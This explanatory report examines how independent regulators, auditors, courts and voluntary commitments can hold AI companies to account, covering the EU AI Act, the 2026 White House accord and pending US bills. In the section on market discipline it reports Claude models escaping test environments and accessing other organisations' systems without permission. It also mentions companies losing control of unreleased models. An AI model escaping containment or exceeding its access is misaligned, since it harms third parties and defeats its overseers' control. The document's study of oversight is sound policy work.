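# Independent regulators as a check on AI companies

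## What independent oversight consists of

Independent oversight of an AI company means that people who neither work for the company nor take orders from it check what it does, and that there are consequences when they find a fault. AI companies here are firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train and release advanced AI models. The outsiders can be civil servants, auditors, judges, academics or reporters. Unlike the others, a regulator is a public body with legal authority to supervise companies and enforce rules on them. Medicines, banks and electricity networks have had regulators for decades, but AI has few of its own so far. People who agree that outsiders should hold AI companies to account still disagree about which outsiders should do it and what powers they should have.

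### Five stages and the powers they need

Independent oversight consists of setting a rule, finding out what the company is doing, judging whether its conduct meets the rule, compelling a change if it does not, and punishing the breach. Each step requires its own power, and an oversight body can easily have one and lack the next.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a useful example because it has provisions for every stage of oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines these provisions article by article. The duties for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in certain regulated products or in fields such as education and justice, do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

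Binding rules must come from a legislature or from a regulator that the legislature has authorized to write them. Definite rules are easier to enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, must write standards that are practicable and stated in objective terms, according to its *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025). The AI Act is less definite. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) can comply with the Act, and it asks them to choose the safety measures they consider "appropriate" and to justify the choice. An inspector could establish every fact about a developer and still struggle to say whether it had broken a rule like that.

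To find out what a company is doing, a regulator needs investigative powers. It must be able to order the company to hand over documents or data (an information request), inspect its premises, and compel testimony from employees, with a penalty for refusing to answer or lying. For AI companies, it also needs access to the model itself, which comes in degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, defines black-box access as being able to send a model inputs and read its outputs without seeing inside. White-box access lets the examiner inspect and run the model's internal parameters. Gray-box access falls in between and might include the model's intermediate reasoning.

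The AI Act gives these powers mainly to national market surveillance authorities, which already police the safety of ordinary products. They may demand full documentation and datasets, enter business premises unannounced, take product samples apart and, under certain conditions, read source code. The EU AI Office has similar powers over developers of the riskiest general-purpose models. The authorities should get much of their information without inspections, because the Act also requires companies to report serious incidents and lets outsiders submit complaints.

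Judging means comparing the facts with the rule, and independent oversight at this stage depends on whether anyone can overrule the company's own judgment. The AI Act does not require approval before an AI system goes on sale. The provider decides how risky its system is, which duties follow and whether it has met them, and the law requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. Even a conscientious provider may struggle to classify its system. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert-led study of 106 AI uses in which nearly 40 percent did not fall conclusively into any of the risk categories. The authorities' power to re-examine a system that its provider has declared not high-risk is therefore important.

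The regulator can then issue a corrective order, which is a binding instruction to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall a product. If a company needs a licence to operate, the regulator can also revoke it. *The governance of sector regulators*, a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that most of the 163 energy, telecoms, transport and water regulators it covered could issue or revoke licences. The AI Act has no general licence for developers, so authorities have none to revoke, but they can order a product off the market.

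Fines are the usual punishment for past violations. Unlike a recall, which repairs cars already sold, a fine is supposed to make the next manufacturer more careful. Fines also help enforce the earlier stages of oversight. A US carmaker that fails to tell NHTSA or its customers about a defect risks a civil penalty for that failure alone, and without some such penalty companies could ignore a regulator's requests for information. The European Commission depends on such fines. It needs national authorities to force entry into an uncooperative company, but it can fine the company for not cooperating.

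### The four parts of independence

An overseer is independent when neither the companies it oversees nor the government of the day directs it. Lawyers and political scientists usually judge this by who appoints and removes its leaders, who controls its budget, who picks its staff, and whether anyone may instruct it on a particular case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation, covers all four in its rules for national privacy regulators.

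It requires members to be appointed through a transparent procedure for terms of at least four years, and allows their dismissal only for serious misconduct or when they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Without such limits, a minister could influence regulators through the threat of dismissal, with little need to give them instructions. US law has recently moved the other way for some agencies. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down the limits on the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, though it kept similar limits for the central bank.

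The privacy regulators must also have separate public budgets and enough money to do their work. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries and found that 88 percent received annual allocations, which gives whoever sets the budget a regular opportunity to show displeasure. A budget freeze can also put pressure on a regulator. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission has had £17.1 million a year since 2012, and its chair told a parliamentary committee that the freeze amounted to a 35 percent reduction, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

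Control over staff matters for a similar reason. The European rules let each privacy regulator choose its own staff, who answer only to it. The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022) reports that about a quarter of regulators need the executive's permission to recruit. A delay in granting permission can leave an investigation short of staff, just as a refusal can.

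The last part is the ban on instructions. Members of a privacy regulator must "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody", which stops a minister from telling them to treat a particular company more gently. A parliament can still rewrite the law they apply, so they remain under democratic control.

By these measures, a body can have strong powers but weak independence. Spain's AI supervision agency, which began work in June 2024, has authority to inspect and sanction. The government's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI presides over it, and three ministries have seats on its governing council. The agency may well act firmly against companies, but it is poorly placed to resist a government that wants to favour a particular company.

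Legal independence is also a poor guide to independence in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) compared the two for 16 European regulators, measuring legal independence from statutes and practical independence from signs such as how often officials moved between the regulator and politics. Legal independence accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in practical independence from politicians. Sixteen cases are too few to show that the law makes no difference, but some of the mismatches are large. Germany's financial regulator looked more independent than its statute would suggest, and Sweden's looked less so. Gilardi and Maggetti add that regulators must also be independent in practice from the industry they regulate. Regulatory capture is the usual name for a regulator coming to serve the companies instead of the public.

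### Who does the checking

Writers on product safety and on AI both sort checks into first-, second- and third-party, but they define the terms differently. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, defines the first party as the maker of a product, the second as its buyer, and the third as an independent body with no interest in the sale. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, also treats the maker as the first party, but it defines a second-party auditor as a contractor the company hires and counts only someone with no contract with the company as a third party. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "third-party" for outsiders generally, including those who examine a developer's secrets under an agreement with it.

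The distinction matters because a company can gain credit by meeting the looser definition while readers assume it met the stricter one. The hiring-software firm pymetrics described a peer-reviewed study of its product as a third-party audit. The company had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors, and many researchers objected in an open letter. In the broad sense, a third-party audit is any assessment by people outside the company, so readers have reason to ask each time who pays the auditor and who decides what gets published.

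Self-certification is at the other end, where a company's own declaration that it meets a standard is enough. Car safety in the United States works this way. NHTSA does not approve models before they go on sale. Instead, the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets every applicable federal standard, and the law requires it to take "reasonable care" in doing so. But the standards are binding, and the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* notes that NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle violates them. Self-certification therefore removes the outside check before sale, but a regulator may still provide one at other stages.

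A voluntary commitment is weaker in law because it is a public promise that no statute requires. In 2016, for example, twenty carmakers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on virtually all new cars by the reporting year that began in September 2022, according to NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016). All twenty did so, five of them only in 2023, according to the car-shopping site Cars.com in *IIHS, Consumer Reports*. NHTSA could not have fined a carmaker for breaking the promise.

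### Testing institutes are not regulators

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test advanced models, in some cases before release. They work by agreement with developers and cannot punish one that declines to take part or ignores their findings, so they are not regulators. They are also not independent in the full sense above, since both are part of government departments.

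*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that testing by outside experts found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. This is decent evidence that such experts find things a company has missed. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a problem were expensive to fix, because the companies in these cases chose to let the testers in and to act on the results. The paper also observes that when developers share non-public information with outside assessors, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

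Britain has both kinds of body. Computer Weekly reports that at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities involving AI, and that none deals only with AI. The three that testified to the parliamentary committee in February 2026 said that their powers apply to how people use AI, and that they cannot approve or refuse a new AI product. So the institute may see a model before the public does but cannot block its release, while the regulators with legal powers get involved once the model is in use.

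### Checks outside the state

Private parties can also oversee companies by suing them. A court can order a company to produce documents, stop a practice or pay damages. To sue, a litigant needs standing, the legal right to bring the particular case. Suing over the breach of a statute may also require a private right of action, meaning that the statute itself lets private parties sue. The AI Act contains no such right, although people can still bring claims under other European laws.

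Researchers and journalists mostly have to work from the outside, using what a product or a public record reveals. *Who Audits the Auditors?* gives the best-known case. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a commercial system that scored how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. ProPublica had no contract with the vendor and did not need its permission. Whistleblowers, employees who disclose wrongdoing, can reveal what managers knew and when, which outside testing usually cannot. European law protects those who report breaches of the AI Act.

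Apart from litigants, these people cannot compel a company to do anything. They are good at finding things out, but after that they depend on the company's embarrassment, worried customers, or a regulator that acts on the evidence.

### Where opinions divide

Some people would let developers agree on standards and certify their own compliance, arguing that developers know the technology best and can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. Others want a public regulator that can investigate and punish any developer, arguing that weaker arrangements constrain only the developers that choose to comply. A third group would divide the work among private auditors, courts and public watchdogs, so that no institution holds all the power over AI or becomes a single point of failure.

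The positions overlap somewhat. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for instance, proposes that private firms do most of the auditing while governments set the rules and discipline bad auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compares audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, concludes that audits alone are unlikely to produce accountability and that much depends on the institutions around them.

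Much of the disagreement is about facts. Self-certification without a regulator is attractive only if companies keep promises that nobody enforces. A regulator justifies its cost if it can see inside a developer, if its orders and fines change what developers do, and if it can stay independent of both a far richer industry and the government that funds it. Dividing the work depends on auditors and researchers getting deep enough access, and on lawsuits, reporting and leaks having an effect even when no regulator follows them up.

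## The case for voluntary standards and self-certification

In the United States, people who would leave AI safety mainly to the developers now run the government. When the White House announced an agreement with six AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, takes a similar view, and so do the US Chamber of Commerce and some free-market think tanks. Cruz would keep existing law on fraud, contracts and negligence but opposes adding broad new rules for AI.

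### Why leave it to the developers

Developers know their own systems best because they train the models and see them fail in testing. A regulator would learn most of this from them, and later. The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market think tank, argues more broadly in *Too Much Order, Too Soon* that knowledge about AI safety is scattered among many firms and customers and emerges as they experiment. It says even a non-binding "term sheet" agreed between the White House and industry could create "the wrong kind of certainty", because boards, investors and lawyers would start to treat it as the definition of responsible AI. This argument counts against the administration's own agreements with the industry as well as against a regulator.

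The argument is a good reason to have developers design and run the tests, but a weaker reason to let the results go unchecked by anyone else. US carmakers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration still oversees the companies.

Rules written now may also become outdated. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, describes binding law as difficult to change once established, and a statute that named particular tests could still require them after newer models had made them useless. Cruz's SANDBOX Act is meant to deal with such rules. It would let a developer request a two-year waiver from an obstructive federal regulation if the developer agreed in writing to mitigate risks to health or consumers, according to Cruz's September 2025 hearing statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. Companies can change a voluntary standard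 without a waiver as soon as they learn something new, though they can weaken it just as quickly.

Another argument for voluntary standards is competition with China. Trump told reporters in May 2026 that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", and Cruz warns that a Chinese victory in AI would risk a world order built on surveillance and coercion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as reported in Tampa Free Press' *US Warned*. The strength of this argument depends on how much a given rule would delay developers, which Cruz does not estimate in his statement. Waiting for a licence could delay a developer by months. Reporting accidents would take far less time, so the race with China is a better argument against licensing than against oversight in general.

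Supporters also believe that the market already disciplines AI companies. A developer whose model leaks a bank's data will lose the bank's business, and an insurer that covers such damage has reason to ask about safety before selling a policy. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026, is a fair example of restraint without a regulator. Mythos appeared able to find security holes in much of the world's software, and Anthropic let only a small group of partners use it, later adding another 150 organisations, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

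Market discipline works less well when the people harmed are not customers. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The owners of those systems could not have protected themselves by choosing a different AI supplier. Cruz argues that the courts can deal with such cases, since "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI". But he also wants to repeat the light-touch internet policy of the 1990s, and IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control* notes that this policy included shielding companies from liability. If Congress did the same for AI, the courts could hold AI companies liable in fewer cases.

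Some supporters distrust the regulator more than they distrust the companies. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told O'Brien that even a voluntary testing scheme could let officials "weaponize" their discretion against a company in conflict with the government. He named Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

### The 2023 commitments

The main precedent dates from the Biden administration, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight principles at the White House on 21 July 2023. They promised, among other things, to test their models internally and externally for a list of risks, and to tell the public what their systems could and could not do. Much of the wording was loose. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days later, points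 to verbs such as "developing" and "prioritizing" and notes that some of the promised practices were already common at these companies.

The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding rules. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI that October, and President Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office in January 2025. Supporters of voluntary standards can fairly point out that government rules do not always last either, although a statute would have been much harder for a new president to undo. Researchers have since studied how well the companies kept their commitments.

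### Government testing by agreement

Trump's scheme for testing models before release is also voluntary. His executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how capable AI models are at cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

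Developers do not have to take part or wait for approval. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing or preclearance requirement, and EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) adds that a compulsory scheme would probably need an act of Congress, except for companies that sell to the government. Even the voluntary order was a compromise, since an earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump called off the signing of that draft in May because he thought it might slow American companies down.

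The scheme could still do some good. It gives officials time to prepare their own defences and raise concerns in private, and a company may be more candid with an agency that cannot punish it. By August the companies had agreed to the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it. The public therefore does not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for a benchmark of hacking ability but is harder to defend for the rest of the framework, which the order did not classify, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out. Staying out of the scheme is also unlikely to hurt a company's reputation if its customers cannot tell which companies have joined.

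### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the most complete attempt so far to put self-regulation in writing. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk), and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

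Each company promised four layers of "controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. The accord had no dates at first, but on 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*.

| Layer | What the company promised | Date |
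| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
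| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and see that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, sets no penalty for breaking a promise and gives nobody the job of enforcing one. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

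The dates are an improvement, because in January anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. But the auditor has to assess whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so an honest auditor could approve weak controls that worked as designed. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has caused problems in other industries. None of the four layers requires a report to the government or the public.

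The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, follows up on the accord. Its first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. One of the task force's vice chairs is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force's leaders warned that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Trump's AI task force starts work*. But the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so it is unclear what the task force would do to a company that ignored the warning.

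The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress has not done so. A Republican objection blocked one AI safety bill in the Senate, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

### How a promise can become enforceable

A company that voluntarily makes a public promise may not legally mislead people about it. This is the best reply to critics who say that promises without a penalty are empty. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the states have nearly identical laws. A 2023 legal commentary argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use Section 5 to enforce that year's White House commitments, even though they contain "wiggle room".

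The FTC has brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Companies joined those programmes voluntarily and certified their own compliance, much as AI developers would under a voluntary standard, so the cases are a precedent for acting against developers that certify falsely.

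Suppose a developer announces on its website that an independent auditor has assessed its safety controls. To win a deception case, the FTC would have to prove roughly three things: that the company made a claim to consumers, that the claim was false or misleading, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or use. The claim can be express or implied, and it can appear in a blog post or at a public event. Whether it is false or misleading depends on the overall impression it would leave on a reasonable consumer. The FTC would not have to prove intent to deceive.

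If no audit had taken place, the announcement would be easy to prove false. If the auditor had examined only one model out of five, the case would depend on what a reasonable customer took the announcement to mean. Materiality could be harder to prove. A hospital choosing an AI supplier may well care about audits, but a person using a free chatbot may never have heard of them.

The FTC has already applied this reasoning to a claim about how a company built its AI. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and said it had developed the tool using a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the underlying model was trained mainly to classify academic writing. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the final order bars Workado from making false or unsupported claims. This is a modest remedy,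 since it corrects what a company says about its product but does not improve the product itself.

Securities law gives investors similar protection, but violations are harder to prove. Under the main US anti-fraud rule, the government must show that a false statement would matter to a reasonable investor and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. Risk warnings make it harder for investors to claim they were misled about a danger. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a general warning would not excuse a specific lie, such as a claim that an audit had happened when it had not.

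### Where deception law falls short

Vague promises are hard to enforce. Anyone who knows the facts can tell whether a company kept a promise to "hire an external auditor by 31 December". A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to prove false, and a company that promised to "aim" for a board meeting in January has kept its word if it tried. The automatic-braking pledge that twenty carmakers made in 2016 was easy to check because it covered a single feature and gave a date, but most AI safety promises are less specific. Consumers also cannot be misled by a promise they have never seen, so a company cannot be held to an unpublished testing framework unless it talks about it.

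A company can also avoid deceiving customers by withdrawing a promise before breaking it. If it announces in March that it will no longer use outside auditors and then stops in April, it has not deceived its customers about April. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that steer their systems' answers towards hidden goals. Under the proposal, a company can avoid deceiving users by disclosing those goals clearly enough to change what users expect, but fine print would not be enough. The same logic would probably protect a developer that openly dropped a safety promise. The only consequence would be publicity, so this legal backstop is weakest when a company decides that a promise has become too burdensome and is willing to say so.

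Enforcement also depends on someone being willing to bring a case. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its earlier investigations for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the agency set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service whose users could have generated fake reviews. The FTC still pursues false claims about AI products, but none of the cases DiResta describes concerns a safety promise by a leading developer. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC when DiResta wrote in August, is also a vice chair of the task force that follows up on the accord. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. If a signatory broke its commitments and the White House preferred to overlook it, a state attorney general would most likely have to bring any deception case.

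## The case for a public regulator with power to investigate and punish

Deception law can stop a company from lying about its safety work, but it cannot make the company do that work. Supporters of a public regulator want a law that requires it. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, argues that the companies pioneering AI should not be regulating themselves, as Grube (2026) reported in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*. Some reasons for agreeing with him do not call for a regulator with strong powers, since a law that only made companies disclose more would deal with part of the problem.

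### Why advocates want compulsion

Market pressure does little to protect people who could be harmed by a model but have no contract with its developer. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent $200 million of expected damage, only $20 million of which would fall on the developer. Society would gain from the safeguard, but buying it would leave the developer $30 million worse off. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of the other $180 million, but only after the harm has happened, and only up to what the company has. Disclosure also does little, because a water utility that reads about a model's hacking skills in a published report cannot opt out of being a target. Somebody therefore has to make the developer buy the safeguard.

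Outsiders also have trouble judging how dangerous a model is, because the developer runs most of the tests and chooses what to publish. Disclosure rules help a lot. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) explains.

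Even a disclosure rule needs some investigative power behind it. A company that never looked for a dangerous capability can truthfully report that it found none, and one that did find such a capability may leave it out if nobody can demand the test records. Some findings are also unsafe to publish, such as a reliable way of getting a model to help design a pathogen, so an official has to read them on the public's behalf.

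Competition can also keep a developer from being as careful as it wants to be. If two rivals would both prefer to spend another two months on testing, but whichever waits alone will lose customers to the other, neither waits, even if both publish their test schedules. A rule that binds both companies would let them do the extra testing without losing customers to each other.

The legislators behind the three state laws have also called on the leading companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Such a pact could work without a regulator, but a signatory could leave it, and a developer that never signed would benefit from the others' restraint. A US regulator would face a milder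 version of this problem, because it could apply its rules to a Chinese model sold in the United States but not to one that a Chinese company used only at home.

Companies can also drop a promise once it becomes expensive. A disclosure law can slow them down by making each developer's published safety framework binding, with fines for breaches. But the developer can still rewrite the framework. Under the main House bill of 2026, it would only have to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change. That rule alone would let a company delete a costly safeguard and explain why, so the bill also directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks that companies cannot edit. The protection this gives depends on how demanding those requirements are.

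### What the coalition asked the Senate for

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, which was then working on an AI bill. One signatory, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), published the letter. The others included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies.

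They wanted the government, not the companies, to set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits, and examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep or pass stricter laws. Their reasons were that summer's incidents involving AI agents, several whistleblower accounts, and companies' lack of openness about losing control of unreleased models. They accepted that voluntary transparency was a step forward but wrote that it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

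The demand for government-set standards goes well beyond disclosure, and competition and broken promises justify it more than they justify the other demands. The signatories did not say which agency should write the standards, what the standards should contain or how large the penalties should be, and the bills in Congress differ most on these points.

### Earlier attempts

Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to popularise the idea of a dedicated agency in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create one to license the most capable models and take the licence away from companies that broke safety standards. Two years later he asked senators for regulation that would not slow companies down.

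A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have created a state regulator called the Board of Frontier Models, according to a legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Five US senators from both parties proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. Congress did not create the office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most pro-regulatory state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law.

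### The bills in Congress

None of the current federal proposals has become law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the most demanding one, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (a model's internal parameters) on request, and could not release a model without complying, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A year later, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

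Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a lighter arrangement in July 2026. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) its model, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. A board inside the standards agency NIST would decide which capabilities make a model dangerous enough to be covered. A developer that released a covered model without submitting it would have seven days to withdraw it and hand it over, and could otherwise owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. But the developer would not have to follow the NSA's advice after testing.

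By September, Warner and Schatz were promoting a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to give the government 45 days of access to any new model before release. Companies that did not comply would face daily penalties. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected, as Belmore reported. A single objection blocks a bill under that procedure, so his is little evidence of how many senators would vote for it.

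Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft in June 2026. Obernolte introduced its successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. The act is the most detailed of the designs, and it places more duties on larger developers.

Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a safety report by the time it releases the model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The June draft had allowed 15 days for most incidents, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outsider to audit their compliance every year. The very largest would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, which would report at least every six months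 on whether the framework itself was adequate. Auditors under the White House accord, by contrast, check only that a company's controls work as the company intended.

Breaching these duties could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a verifier's advice, although it requires Commerce to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. It also doesn't give officials the power to enter premises or compel testimony, which European authorities have in some cases. Officials would rely on what companies and auditors send them, supporting papers they can request, and extra assessments they can order at any time.

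The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings, and the developer could challenge it in court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations up to ten years in prison. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic has proposed a bill that has the same thresholds and would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model.

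The government could therefore learn of dangers it has little power to act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident a company must report, such as losing control of a model, involve no harm. Yet Commerce could suspend the model only if a disaster were close. If the model were merely badly safeguarded, the government could do little more than order another assessment or sue to enforce the reporting and framework rules.

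The House bill also conflicts with what the coalition wanted for the states. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but only for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this turned a floor into a ceiling. The *FRONTIER Act* has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, and states would keep their powers over consumer protection and child safety.

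Senate leaders have been negotiating their own bill. It would place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, names the negotiators as John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Cruz, who has otherwise argued against broad new rules for AI. The senators have published no text, and by 29 September it was unclear whether they could introduce a bill before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

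| Proposal | Who decides | What they can demand | What they can impose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Department of Energy | Code, training data and weights | Ban on release without compliance; at least $1 million a day |
| Warner, July 2026 | NIST board defines dangerous capabilities; NSA tests; Attorney General enforces | Model and weights, 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day for withholding access; advice is voluntary |
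| Schatz and Warner, September 2026 | AI safety board under Commerce | New models, 45 days before release | Daily penalties |
| *FRONTIER Act*, July 2026 | Commerce, with auditors it licenses | Safety reports, incident reports, audits and supporting papers | Up to $1 million a day; emergency suspension, with up to $10 million a day for defying it |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | The government; its exact powers are under discussion | Unsettled, including who runs the tests | Block on release, open to challenge in court |

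### Is a regulator too slow?

The timetable in the *FRONTIER Act* partly supports the critics. Commerce would have 180 days to write its rules. Once the first verifier was licensed, the largest developers would have a year to hire one, and the verifier could take another six months to report. Even if Commerce licensed a verifier on the day its rules appeared, the first report might arrive two years after the law passed, by which time developers would have replaced their leading models several times. The power to suspend a model in an emergency would not depend on any of these steps.

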